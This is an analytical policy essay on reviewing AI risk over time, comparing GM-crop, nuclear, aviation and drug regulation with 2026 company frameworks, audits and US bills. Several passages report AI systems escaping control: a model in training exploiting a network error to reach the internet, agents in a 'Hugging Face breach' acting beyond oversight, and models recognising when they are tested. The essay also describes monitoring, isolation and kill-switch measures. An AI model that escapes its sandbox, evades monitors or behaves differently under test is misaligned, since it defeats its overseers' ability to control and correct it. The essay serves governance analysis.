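Genetically modified crops are closer to open-weight models, because the crops can reproduce beyond their developer's control. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) recognises that living organisms released into the environment may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects. The EU has since amended the directive, but the original version shows how regulators can plan for these risks.

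A company needs consent to release an organism experimentally as well as to sell it. It starts with small, tightly contained releases, then loosens the containment and increases the scale only if the results of each step justify the next. Before selling the organism, the company must field-test it in ecosystems that its use might affect. It must also submit a risk assessment and a plan for monitoring delayed and unforeseen effects as well as expected ones.

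Consent for sale lasts at most ten years. To renew it, the company must apply at least nine months before it expires and provide the monitoring results and any new information about risk. The authority may then change any of the conditions. Expiry puts the burden of proof back on the company, so the authority can start a review without proving harm. However, the company may keep selling the organism until the authority decides, so a slow regulator delays only new products.

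The authority can act before the ten years are up if something goes wrong. A company that learns of a new risk must act immediately and inform the authority, which has 60 days to report on whether to change or end the consent. Any member state with detailed grounds for concern can provisionally ban the organism in its territory. A company that wants to use the organism for a different purpose has to apply again.

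The directive also requires each assessment to consider "cumulative long-term effects", which it defines as the accumulated effects of consents on health and the environment. Assessors must also account for modified organisms already in the environment. For AI, this would mean assessing how a new model would interact with those already in use, and their combined effect. But the directive sets no cap on the total effect, as a risk budget would, so each authority still has to judge how much is acceptable.

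Ending consent for a release may not remove the organism. The directive asks governments only to look for ways to make control or retrieval easier in a severe emergency, but it requires them to keep registers of where people grow modified crops, so inspectors would at least know where to start looking. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no record of who is running copies.

### Nuclear plants

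After decades of repairs and modifications, a nuclear plant may differ considerably from the one regulators first licensed. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore recommends a full safety review about ten years after a plant starts operating, and every ten years after that. These reviews supplement routine checks and special reviews after major events.

The IAEA's draft guide *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* explains why the reviews are ten years apart. In that time, scientific knowledge, safety standards, staff, management and the area around the plant can all change. Modifications that were each acceptable alone might also reduce safety together. Reviewers assess the plant as it now stands, against current standards, so they examine the combined effect of small changes even if each one passed its own review. The same approach would help with AI updates.

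The draft guide lists 14 matters to examine, including ageing equipment, emergency planning, operating procedures and safety culture. A release test of an AI model would cover few such matters, though they can be just as important as what it does cover. A review of how OpenAI's teams shared warnings, for example, might have found a weakness that contributed to the Hugging Face breach and that a test of the model could not have found.

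The plant's operator carries out the review. The regulator checks it, using its own calculations if necessary, and decides whether to take action on the licence. The operator therefore bears the cost and the burden of proof, but it also examines its own work. To reduce that conflict of interest, the guide suggests bringing in independent specialists for some parts of the review, such as safety culture.

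A ten-year interval would be far too long for AI. The nuclear review alone may take up to three years, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a single year. AI regulators would do better to apply the reasons for the interval than to copy its length. If a model, its users and knowledge about its risks change substantially in six months, a thorough review every ten years will miss most of what matters. The IAEA also accepts continuous assessment programmes in place of periodic reviews if they are equally thorough.

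Shutting down a reactor does not remove every danger, so the guide includes reviews of permanently closed plants. An AI company that ends a hosted service has a similar but smaller duty while it keeps the weights, because someone could still steal them.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators can reopen a decision as soon as they learn of a fault. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), part of the online code of US federal regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part and judges that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive may require inspections, repairs or limits on use, and every flight that does not comply is a separate violation.

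The manufacturer must report defects and design a correction, while owners must make sure their aircraft comply. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that the agency usually publishes a proposal and invites comments before issuing a directive. If the danger is imminent, it can send registered owners and operators an emergency directive that takes effect at once.

This system would suit AI in one important respect, because copies of a model share their faults even more completely than aircraft do. A directive still applies to an aircraft that its owner has modified, unless the FAA approves another way to deal with the danger. An AI regulator could likewise require a business that had fine-tuned a faulty model to show that its version was safe. But the FAA knows who owns the aircraft, and an AI regulator might have no way to reach everyone with a copy of an open-weight model.

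The 737 MAX shows that a regulator that can act quickly may still judge badly. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive, which under its own rules meant it thought other aircraft probably had the same unsafe condition. It still let the fleet fly until after the second crash.

### New technology as an experiment on society

All four systems accept that people learn some things about a product only by using it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing any technology with little operational experience is therefore an experiment on society. Introducing Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was an experiment by this definition, whereas building another bridge of a familiar design would not be. A technology can also be familiar in some respects and experimental in others. People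 have run nuclear plants for more than fifty years, but that gives them very little experience of storing waste that will stay dangerous for up to 10,000 years.

Van de Poel begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too heavily to change it. A review before release tries to predict harm while the technology is still easy to change. Van de Poel thinks even good predictions will miss some effects, so he favours introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and making changes before people come to depend on it.

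He proposes 16 conditions for doing this responsibly, based on the ethics of medical experiments. They include informing the people affected, protecting vulnerable groups and sharing the benefits and dangers fairly. He treats them as strong moral reasons that other reasons can sometimes outweigh, and warns against using them as a checklist. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has since applied his framework to workplace AI. Hosted and open-weight models differ especially clearly on four of the conditions.

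Van de Poel wants experimenters to contain risks as far as reasonably possible. The company that runs a hosted model can restrict its tools, filter its answers and keep its weights on secure computers. These measures can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face breach, but the company can strengthen them while the model is in use. The developers of an open-weight model can contain it only until they publish the weights. After that, each user decides what to connect it to and whether to keep any safeguards.

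A company can expand access to a hosted model in small steps, admitting a thousand customers, then ten thousand, and adding new tools one at a time. Publishing weights is a single large step, because the first person to download them can pass them to everyone else. The developer can first offer a hosted version, or release a less capable model and see how people use it, but it still can't publish the full model on a small scale.

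A company that hosts a model can monitor it by recording what users ask and what the model does. Doing so conflicts with users' privacy, which van de Poel says monitoring must respect, and the company still may not learn what people do with the answers. The developer of an open-weight model must rely mostly on public incidents, published modifications and outside researchers. Someone who runs a copy privately can do harm that nobody traces to the model.

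A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't withdraw the copies of an open-weight model. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* notes that calling something an experiment suggests that people can cancel, adjust or withdraw from it. By that standard, putting a model's weights online is more like the final result of an experiment than a new experiment.

Van de Poel requires the experimenter to be willing to stop as well as able to, and a company might not be willing if stopping would lose it a great deal of money. An autumn 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it under contracts it cannot cancel. The article argues that such commitments and shareholder pressure would discourage a pause even if the company's own safety researchers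 recommended one.

Open-weight models have an advantage under another of van de Poel's conditions, avoiding lock-in to one technology. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices, and can adapt it to its needs. When thousands of businesses depend on a hosted model, switching it off may be technically easy but very disruptive.

Consent is hard to obtain for both kinds of model. Customers can stop using a model, but bystanders cannot opt out of an attack by someone else's agent. Van de Poel explains that asking every affected person for consent would be impractical and would give each of them a veto. He instead proposes approval by democratically legitimate bodies, with protection for minorities who might otherwise bear most of the risk. His gradual approach therefore still includes approval.

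Gradual introduction also works only if people survive the mistakes. Van de Poel's conditions on containment and small steps help with this. He also wants experimenters to first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity would not survive the first serious failure, regulators would need a good reason to think the experiment was safe before it began.

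### The case for approval before release

Most ways of dealing with harmful products work after the harm. Courts can order a chemical company to compensate its victims, and insurance can ensure that the money is available. The Common Dreams article points out that nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe that ends civilisation. It therefore calls on Congress to require a federal licence for any leading AI developer that offers shares to the public, with independent evaluation before deployment and legal power to pause training. The requirement would also cover companies already on the stock market, such as Microsoft and Meta.

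This argument is especially strong for open-weight models. A regulator that finds a dangerous fault before release can prevent every public copy by stopping one company, but even a day after release, it may have to find thousands of users in dozens of countries.

Approval also makes companies gather evidence they might prefer not to have. A drug company has good reason to run an expensive trial if it cannot sell the drug without one. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* explains that approval requires the manufacturer to prove safety, so the public and regulators do not have to wait for harm and then prove it happened. Missing evidence therefore delays a release, whereas it may keep a dangerous product on sale if regulators can act only after harm.

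Requiring approval before release also gives the regulator bargaining power. A company that wants permission to sell will usually agree to monitoring, further studies or limits on use. Once the company has millions of customers, the regulator must disrupt their lives to enforce the same demands. The FDA's follow-up requirements and the EU's monitoring plans depend partly on this leverage, so approval can support later monitoring.

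These benefits have persuaded people with different views to consider a similar system for AI. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes both industry leaders and regulators calling for stronger standards in 2023. In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safe before sale*, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, which examined what regulators could learn from the FDA about overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It made recommendations for the businesses that deploy the models as well as for regulators and developers, which makes sense because those businesses can change the risk after release.

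*Certified Safe* (2024) supports serious consideration of approval for the most advanced AI, but argues that governments could not introduce it without preparation. It sets out three urgent priorities for making approval work and four further measures that governments should pursue before applying it to these models. Without reliable tests or enough skilled staff, a regulator might have little basis for its approvals.

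### The case against it

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) examined whether FDA-style approval would work for AI. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They think a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit advanced AI badly, because it is hard to say what the product is, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread from one person or system to another, and many organisations help to develop and use a model. They do not rule out approval, and suggest that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

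A product is easiest to define when it has one purpose. A company that sells software for finding tumours in scans can test it on scans, and *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the FDA's approach fits applications best and may face intractable problems with foundation models. A general chatbot might help with homework, write software or advise someone on a divorce, so no trial could establish that it was safe and effective for every use.

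An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring a developer to show, before approval, only that its model would not give substantial help with biological weapons or escape its operator's control. Other regulators would handle most ordinary harms. The developer would not have to predict every use, but these two things would still be difficult to show because tests can miss rare failures and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

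The bigger difficulty is that the product may change after approval, so the approval no longer describes it. Other fields deal with this by limiting what the approval covers. A genetically modified organism needs new consent for a new purpose, and a modified aircraft remains subject to orders about its original faults. An AI approval could similarly cover a particular set of weights, tools and safeguards. The regulator would then have to decide which changes were large enough to need another review, and many people making changes would have an interest in calling them small.

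Frequent reviews would cause delay. Fricker reports that the FDA took a median of 311 days to review the drugs in Downing's study and finished in less than 200 days for only about a quarter of them. If OpenAI had waited 311 days for each of GPT-4o's five major updates, one after another, the reviews would have taken more than four years. They would have delayed improvements as well as faults, and might have held up an update that fixed a dangerous weakness.

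A regulator could approve urgent repairs quickly and give other products provisional approval while the company gathered more evidence. For example, of the 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 33 had moved to ordinary approval by the end of the study, 11 had left the market and 8 still had their original status. Provisional approval may be reasonable for cancer drugs, because patients have much to lose by waiting. It would be a poor fit for an open-weight model, because the regulator could not withdraw the copies if the later evidence was bad.

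Approval can also make people too confident. A customer might take an official approval to mean that a model is safe for any purpose, and staff might investigate a warning less carefully because the model has passed. Regulators had certified the 737 MAX before either crash. Limiting consents for modified organisms to ten years reduces this danger by reminding people that the evidence can go out of date, but many problems could still arise before a consent expires.

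Some opponents worry more about the regulator's power than about its mistakes. In autumn 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that the US executive branch could already block or reverse a model's release without following set criteria, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. It feared that a president might use this power to punish a company whose model seemed "too woke" or that refused to cooperate with the government. AI models produce text and pictures, so controlling them can also mean controlling what people say.

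This is a strong argument against unlimited discretion, but a weaker one against a law that sets clear criteria and gives companies a right of appeal. The Common Dreams article shares some of this concern, warning that no administration should use licensing to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI models. But clear criteria are hard to write when nobody knows how to measure the most serious risks, and vague criteria give officials more room to abuse their power.

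Approval before release does not cover training or internal deployment, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. To cover this gap, the Common Dreams article calls for the power to pause training as well as deployment.

Rules in other fields suggest that approval can begin before release. The EU requires consent for field trials of genetically modified organisms and has separate rules for contained work with genetically modified microorganisms. US drug companies need clearance from the FDA before testing most new drugs on people. An AI regulator could require permission before a company begins a very large training run or gives an unreleased model access to its internal systems. The regulator would then need to know what companies were building, inspect their computers and sometimes stop research that had not harmed anyone. Earlier approval would address the gap that METR identified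 in testing before release, but it would also give officials much more of the power that the Cato Institute fears they will abuse.

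## How is AI risk reviewed over time now?

As of early December 2026, AI companies still carry out most reviews of their own models, but they have started to do so earlier and more often. The European Union and several US states also require companies to report incidents or reassess risks, and Congress is considering bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Readers can compare these arrangements by asking what triggers a review, what it examines (a model, a training run or a whole company), who can stop the work or withdraw the model, and whether anyone adds up the risks.

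### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its strictest requirements on a model's abilities. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before deploying it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

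The framework therefore covered some training before the Hugging Face breach in July. But a model can do harm before anyone has established which level it has reached, as happened in the July test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately to decide what could resume. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

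In response to both developments, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. This approach resembles the EU's stepwise rules for genetically modified organisms, but small runs cannot reveal faults that depend on abilities a model gains only in a large run.

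OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had focused on internal deployment and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had left some other tool use unmonitored. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

The monitoring software examines a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software finding something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. A single suspicious action can therefore trigger a review in the middle of a run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and this cost continues for as long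 as people use the model.

An hour is short compared with the weeks of warning signs before the July breach, but some of the agents in that breach acted within minutes. OpenAI has since shortened the last step. A system called Control Room can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November safety statement. Someone still has to decide to give the order, unless OpenAI has automated that decision.

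The same report describes a second failure, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had announced stronger isolation for its research systems only a month earlier, so either the August review missed the error or the error was introduced later. Either way, OpenAI needed to keep looking for faults after the work resumed.

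These pauses are evidence that a company can interrupt expensive work when it finds a serious problem. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and by November it was holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the two training pauses followed security failures, and OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming training. A rule that triggers reviews before such failures occur would be more useful.

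### A safety case before training continues

In late September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

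Training changes the model that a safety case describes, whereas engineers writing a safety case for an aircraft know its design. Evidence about a model halfway through a training run might not apply to it a month later. A company that writes a safety case before continuing training can reassess the model's safety as it changes, but still has to choose how much training to allow between reviews.

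OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models can gain unexpected abilities as they improve. It calls safety cases an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the run's safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and for responding to incidents, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

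If each reviewer has a veto, one reviewer with a well-founded doubt can stop a run even when the majority would approve it. The veto helps much less if all the reviewers rely on the same faulty test. The reviewers also work for the company that wants the model, whereas an outside regulator checks a nuclear operator's review of its own plant.

The guidelines would also make it easier to trace where a developer had used a model that later turned out to be misaligned. Companies use models to write training data and grade other models' answers, so a fault could pass to a successor even after the original model was gone. With good records, staff could find the affected models and try to undo the damage. Reviewing each run on its own would miss this kind of connection between separate decisions.

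The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several other proposals. Developers would track how well models recognise tests and set a level of recognition that would block further progress. They would also store records of agents' actions that nobody could edit later, so investigators could trust the records after an incident. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, where a model encounters new users and tools.

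OpenAI's November account covers these later stages. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use in employees' work, and another before it becomes more widely available. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure that the model will behave as intended. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment. Once employees use a model for their work, it may have access to the internet and the company's code and messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving as intended.

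The second review can use evidence from the first period of real work, which tests on isolated computers could not provide. But if both reviews use the same tests and assumptions, they will probably miss the same faults, so the second review's benefit depends on how much reviewers learn from internal use.

Review also depends on people reporting what they see. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) reported that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for such reports. It might help with the kind of failure that preceded the July breach, when one team did not understand what another had already noticed.

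### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combines regular reporting with decisions about particular models. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, is built around periodic Risk Reports and safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

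These changes have opposing effects. A periodic report can cover gradual changes that don't coincide with a release, such as customers giving agents longer tasks. But a report reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The old pledge specified what Anthropic would do if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, a report that finds them inadequate might have no definite consequence when a rival is close behind.

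Anthropic can still choose to delay training, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest part of training, so this delay came earlier in the process than OpenAI's pauses. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he encouraged other leading companies to take similar steps. A company that delays alone reduces its own risk during the delay but may fall behind less careful rivals, and this problem persuaded Anthropic to weaken its pledge.

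### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can look for problems that a company's staff have overlooked or would prefer not to publicise. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies as part of a periodic exercise, instead of examining a single model at its release. Periodic assessment suits dangers from internal deployment because it doesn't have to wait for a product release. Assessors can also check whether a company's safeguards have kept up with its models.

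Periodic assessments can't cover incidents that happen after they are published. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened about two months after the report. METR also has no authority to stop a training run or withdraw a model, so its findings matter only if companies, customers or governments respond to them.

In November OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its work from inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on its task, each organisation can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and speak to the researchers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

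Apollo's assessment follows the risk through several stages of a model's life. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could fail separately. For instance, a model might pass every test and still misbehave in use, and then the third claim would fail while the second appeared to hold. Examining all four claims gives Apollo more chances to find a problem than testing the finished model would.

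Apollo plans to publish two reports, but the agreement limits what it can include. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could make it harder to publish problems that employees discuss but don't document.

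The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the company has fallen short of a promise. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. The November agreements instead give them the access each assessment is judged to need, so they may not be able to follow an unexpected clue into another team's work as an employee could. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so access may still expand.

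OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House group, has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

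The deadline could make outside assessments normal across the industry, but their usefulness will depend on what auditors may see, how often they repeat the work and whether a bad finding has consequences. A company that can choose its auditor and limit the auditor's access might meet the deadline without learning much.

### What do laws require after release?

The EU's AI Act applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out how their developers can comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet these requirements and those of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). For each model, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgment. For example, if the judgment relied on a model having no internet access, connecting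 the model to the internet would be a reason to reassess the risk.

For models covered by the EU law, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the original justification. Its three examples roughly match different ways that risk can grow: further training might change the model's abilities, new uses or connections to other systems might make it more dangerous, or a serious incident might show that the original assessment was wrong. When OpenAI updates a model, it may also run a smaller set of tests to find out whether the model needs a full assessment.

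Time can trigger a review as well. Every six months OpenAI will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if:

- the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- it considers the model similarly safe or safer under a test in the Code.

Under the first exception, OpenAI could miss a change outside the model. For example, criminals might find a new use for abilities that testers measured correctly a year ago, and the six-monthly check alone would not require a new report. OpenAI's other triggers should cover this if the company learns about it, but the main advantage of a scheduled review is that nobody has to notice the danger first. The second exception avoids writing a report that will soon be out of date. However, the next release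 may be delayed, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was, while people continue to use the older model.

The regular check, if limited to the most capable models, can also miss risks that come from dependence or widespread use. An older model may have far more users than the newest one, and businesses may have connected it to more of their systems, so it may be more important to review.

OpenAI's framework covers internal use more narrowly than released models, applying only in some cases when a model might escape human oversight. The company acknowledges that tests before release give only a lower limit on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. It also thinks monitoring after release addresses many risks of harmful manipulation, such as AI-run influence campaigns, better than testing beforehand.

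The EU law lets the European Commission read reports, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that does not comply. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would be effective if the model was hosted, but not against copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

California relies more heavily on disclosure. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the US rules, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can then learn about a danger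 before release, provided the developer has looked for it and described it honestly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An annual audit should make it harder for a company to publish a safety policy and ignore it. But an auditor could find that a company had followed its policy even if the policy allowed too much risk, so whether the Illinois audits reduce risk will depend partly on how good the policies are.

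A state can also take an AI company to court. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern the company's culture and a pattern across many incidents, which reviews of individual models might not cover. However, a court case is a slow way to discover such a pattern, and it starts only after the incidents.

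### Who could block a model?

Federal policy in the United States has mostly relied on cooperation. Tam describes a voluntary framework under which the government evaluates models' cybersecurity abilities. Hashim, however, writes that requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Both descriptions could be accurate if companies wait for the government's agreement even though no statute requires it. This arrangement might stop a dangerous release, but companies and the public would have no clear rules about how officials decide. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some unreleased models with the companies' agreement, but it has no legal power to block their release.

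Three bills under discussion in Congress would give a federal review a legal basis. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and block dangerous models. The bills differ in when the reviews would happen and who would conduct them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence, based on work by independent organisations, before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been working on a version that would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

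The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities and require a certain amount of human oversight.

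Like the limits Chan and colleagues suggested, this limit could give people time to correct problems between advances. But it would apply to growth in abilities or in the resources used to develop them. Neither directly measures risk, so a company could stay within the limit and still release a poorly protected model.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A company that updated a model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o would make seven or eight major changes in that time.

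The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would apply mainly after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

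Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover that breach. It applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to third parties. The July breach began in a test, and the model responsible for most of the activity had not been released. An operator offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year for the bill to apply, and a new model could be extremely dangerous long before it earned that much.

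Amodei's November outline for legislation would start reviews earlier, with mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also proposes independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. He suggests a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor.

If a company needed each model to build the next, a 60-day waiting period would limit it to six generations a year, and a 90-day period would limit it to four. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per generation, the annual risk from that company's new models would be at most about 0.6% or 0.4%, respectively. The total risk would be higher if several companies were building models this way, or if the risk rose with each generation.

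A wait would matter most if automated research rapidly accelerated AI development. In the earlier example based on estimates by Chan and colleagues, the fifth doubling of software quality takes about six weeks, and later ones take less time. If each doubling required a new model, a 60-day wait would then be longer than the research. Reviewers would gain time to test each model, but they could still miss a fault that takes more than three months to appear.

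Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because he believes that people can build AI safely, that it will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not develop it first. His plan is reasonable if people can correct faults during a slower process. But if people would not survive a superintelligent system's first serious failure, a 90-day wait would help only if reviewers found the fault before the system could act.

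None of these federal proposals has become law. In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three Commerce Department bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but WPXI expects them to struggle to legislate as fast as the technology changes. Trump has also resisted measures that might hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

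### Who adds up the risks?

These arrangements require more frequent reviews of AI risk, but none caps cumulative risk across the industry. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides whether each model's risk is acceptable. It does not combine those judgments across models or years. If it approves ten models, the public knows that the company considered each one's risk acceptable, but not whether it would consider their combined risk acceptable.

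Cumulative risk is hard to review partly because companies and regulators rarely express an acceptable risk as a number. OpenAI does estimate the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and uses these estimates alongside levels of ability and expert judgment. A company could start by adding up its probability estimates for separate decisions, with wide ranges where the evidence is weak, but it can't do this with findings that risks have been "sufficiently" reduced.

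The definition of severe harm also makes slow, widespread damage easy to overlook. OpenAI's framework includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Many small incidents could together exceed either figure even if none did alone, and the accumulative catastrophes that Kasirzadeh describes might begin that way.

| Arrangement | What triggers a review? | What do reviewers examine? | Who can stop or withdraw it? | Does anyone add up the risks? |
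|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | A training run | Any of several senior managers | No, each run has its own case |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Moving to internal use or release | A model and its safeguards | OpenAI | No, it judges one model at a time |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Passage of time | The company's risks | Anthropic | At most for one company |
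| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Passage of time | Four companies | The companies | At most for those four |
| EU law and Code | Changes in abilities or use, serious incidents, six-monthly checks | A model | The developer or the European Commission | No, reports cover individual models |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Incidents and, depending on the state, releases or regular deadlines | Company policies and models | Mainly the developer | No |
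| White House accord | A voluntary commitment to audits | A company's safety controls | The company | No |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Internal deployment or release | A model and the pace of development | The Commerce Secretary | No, but it could limit growth in abilities |
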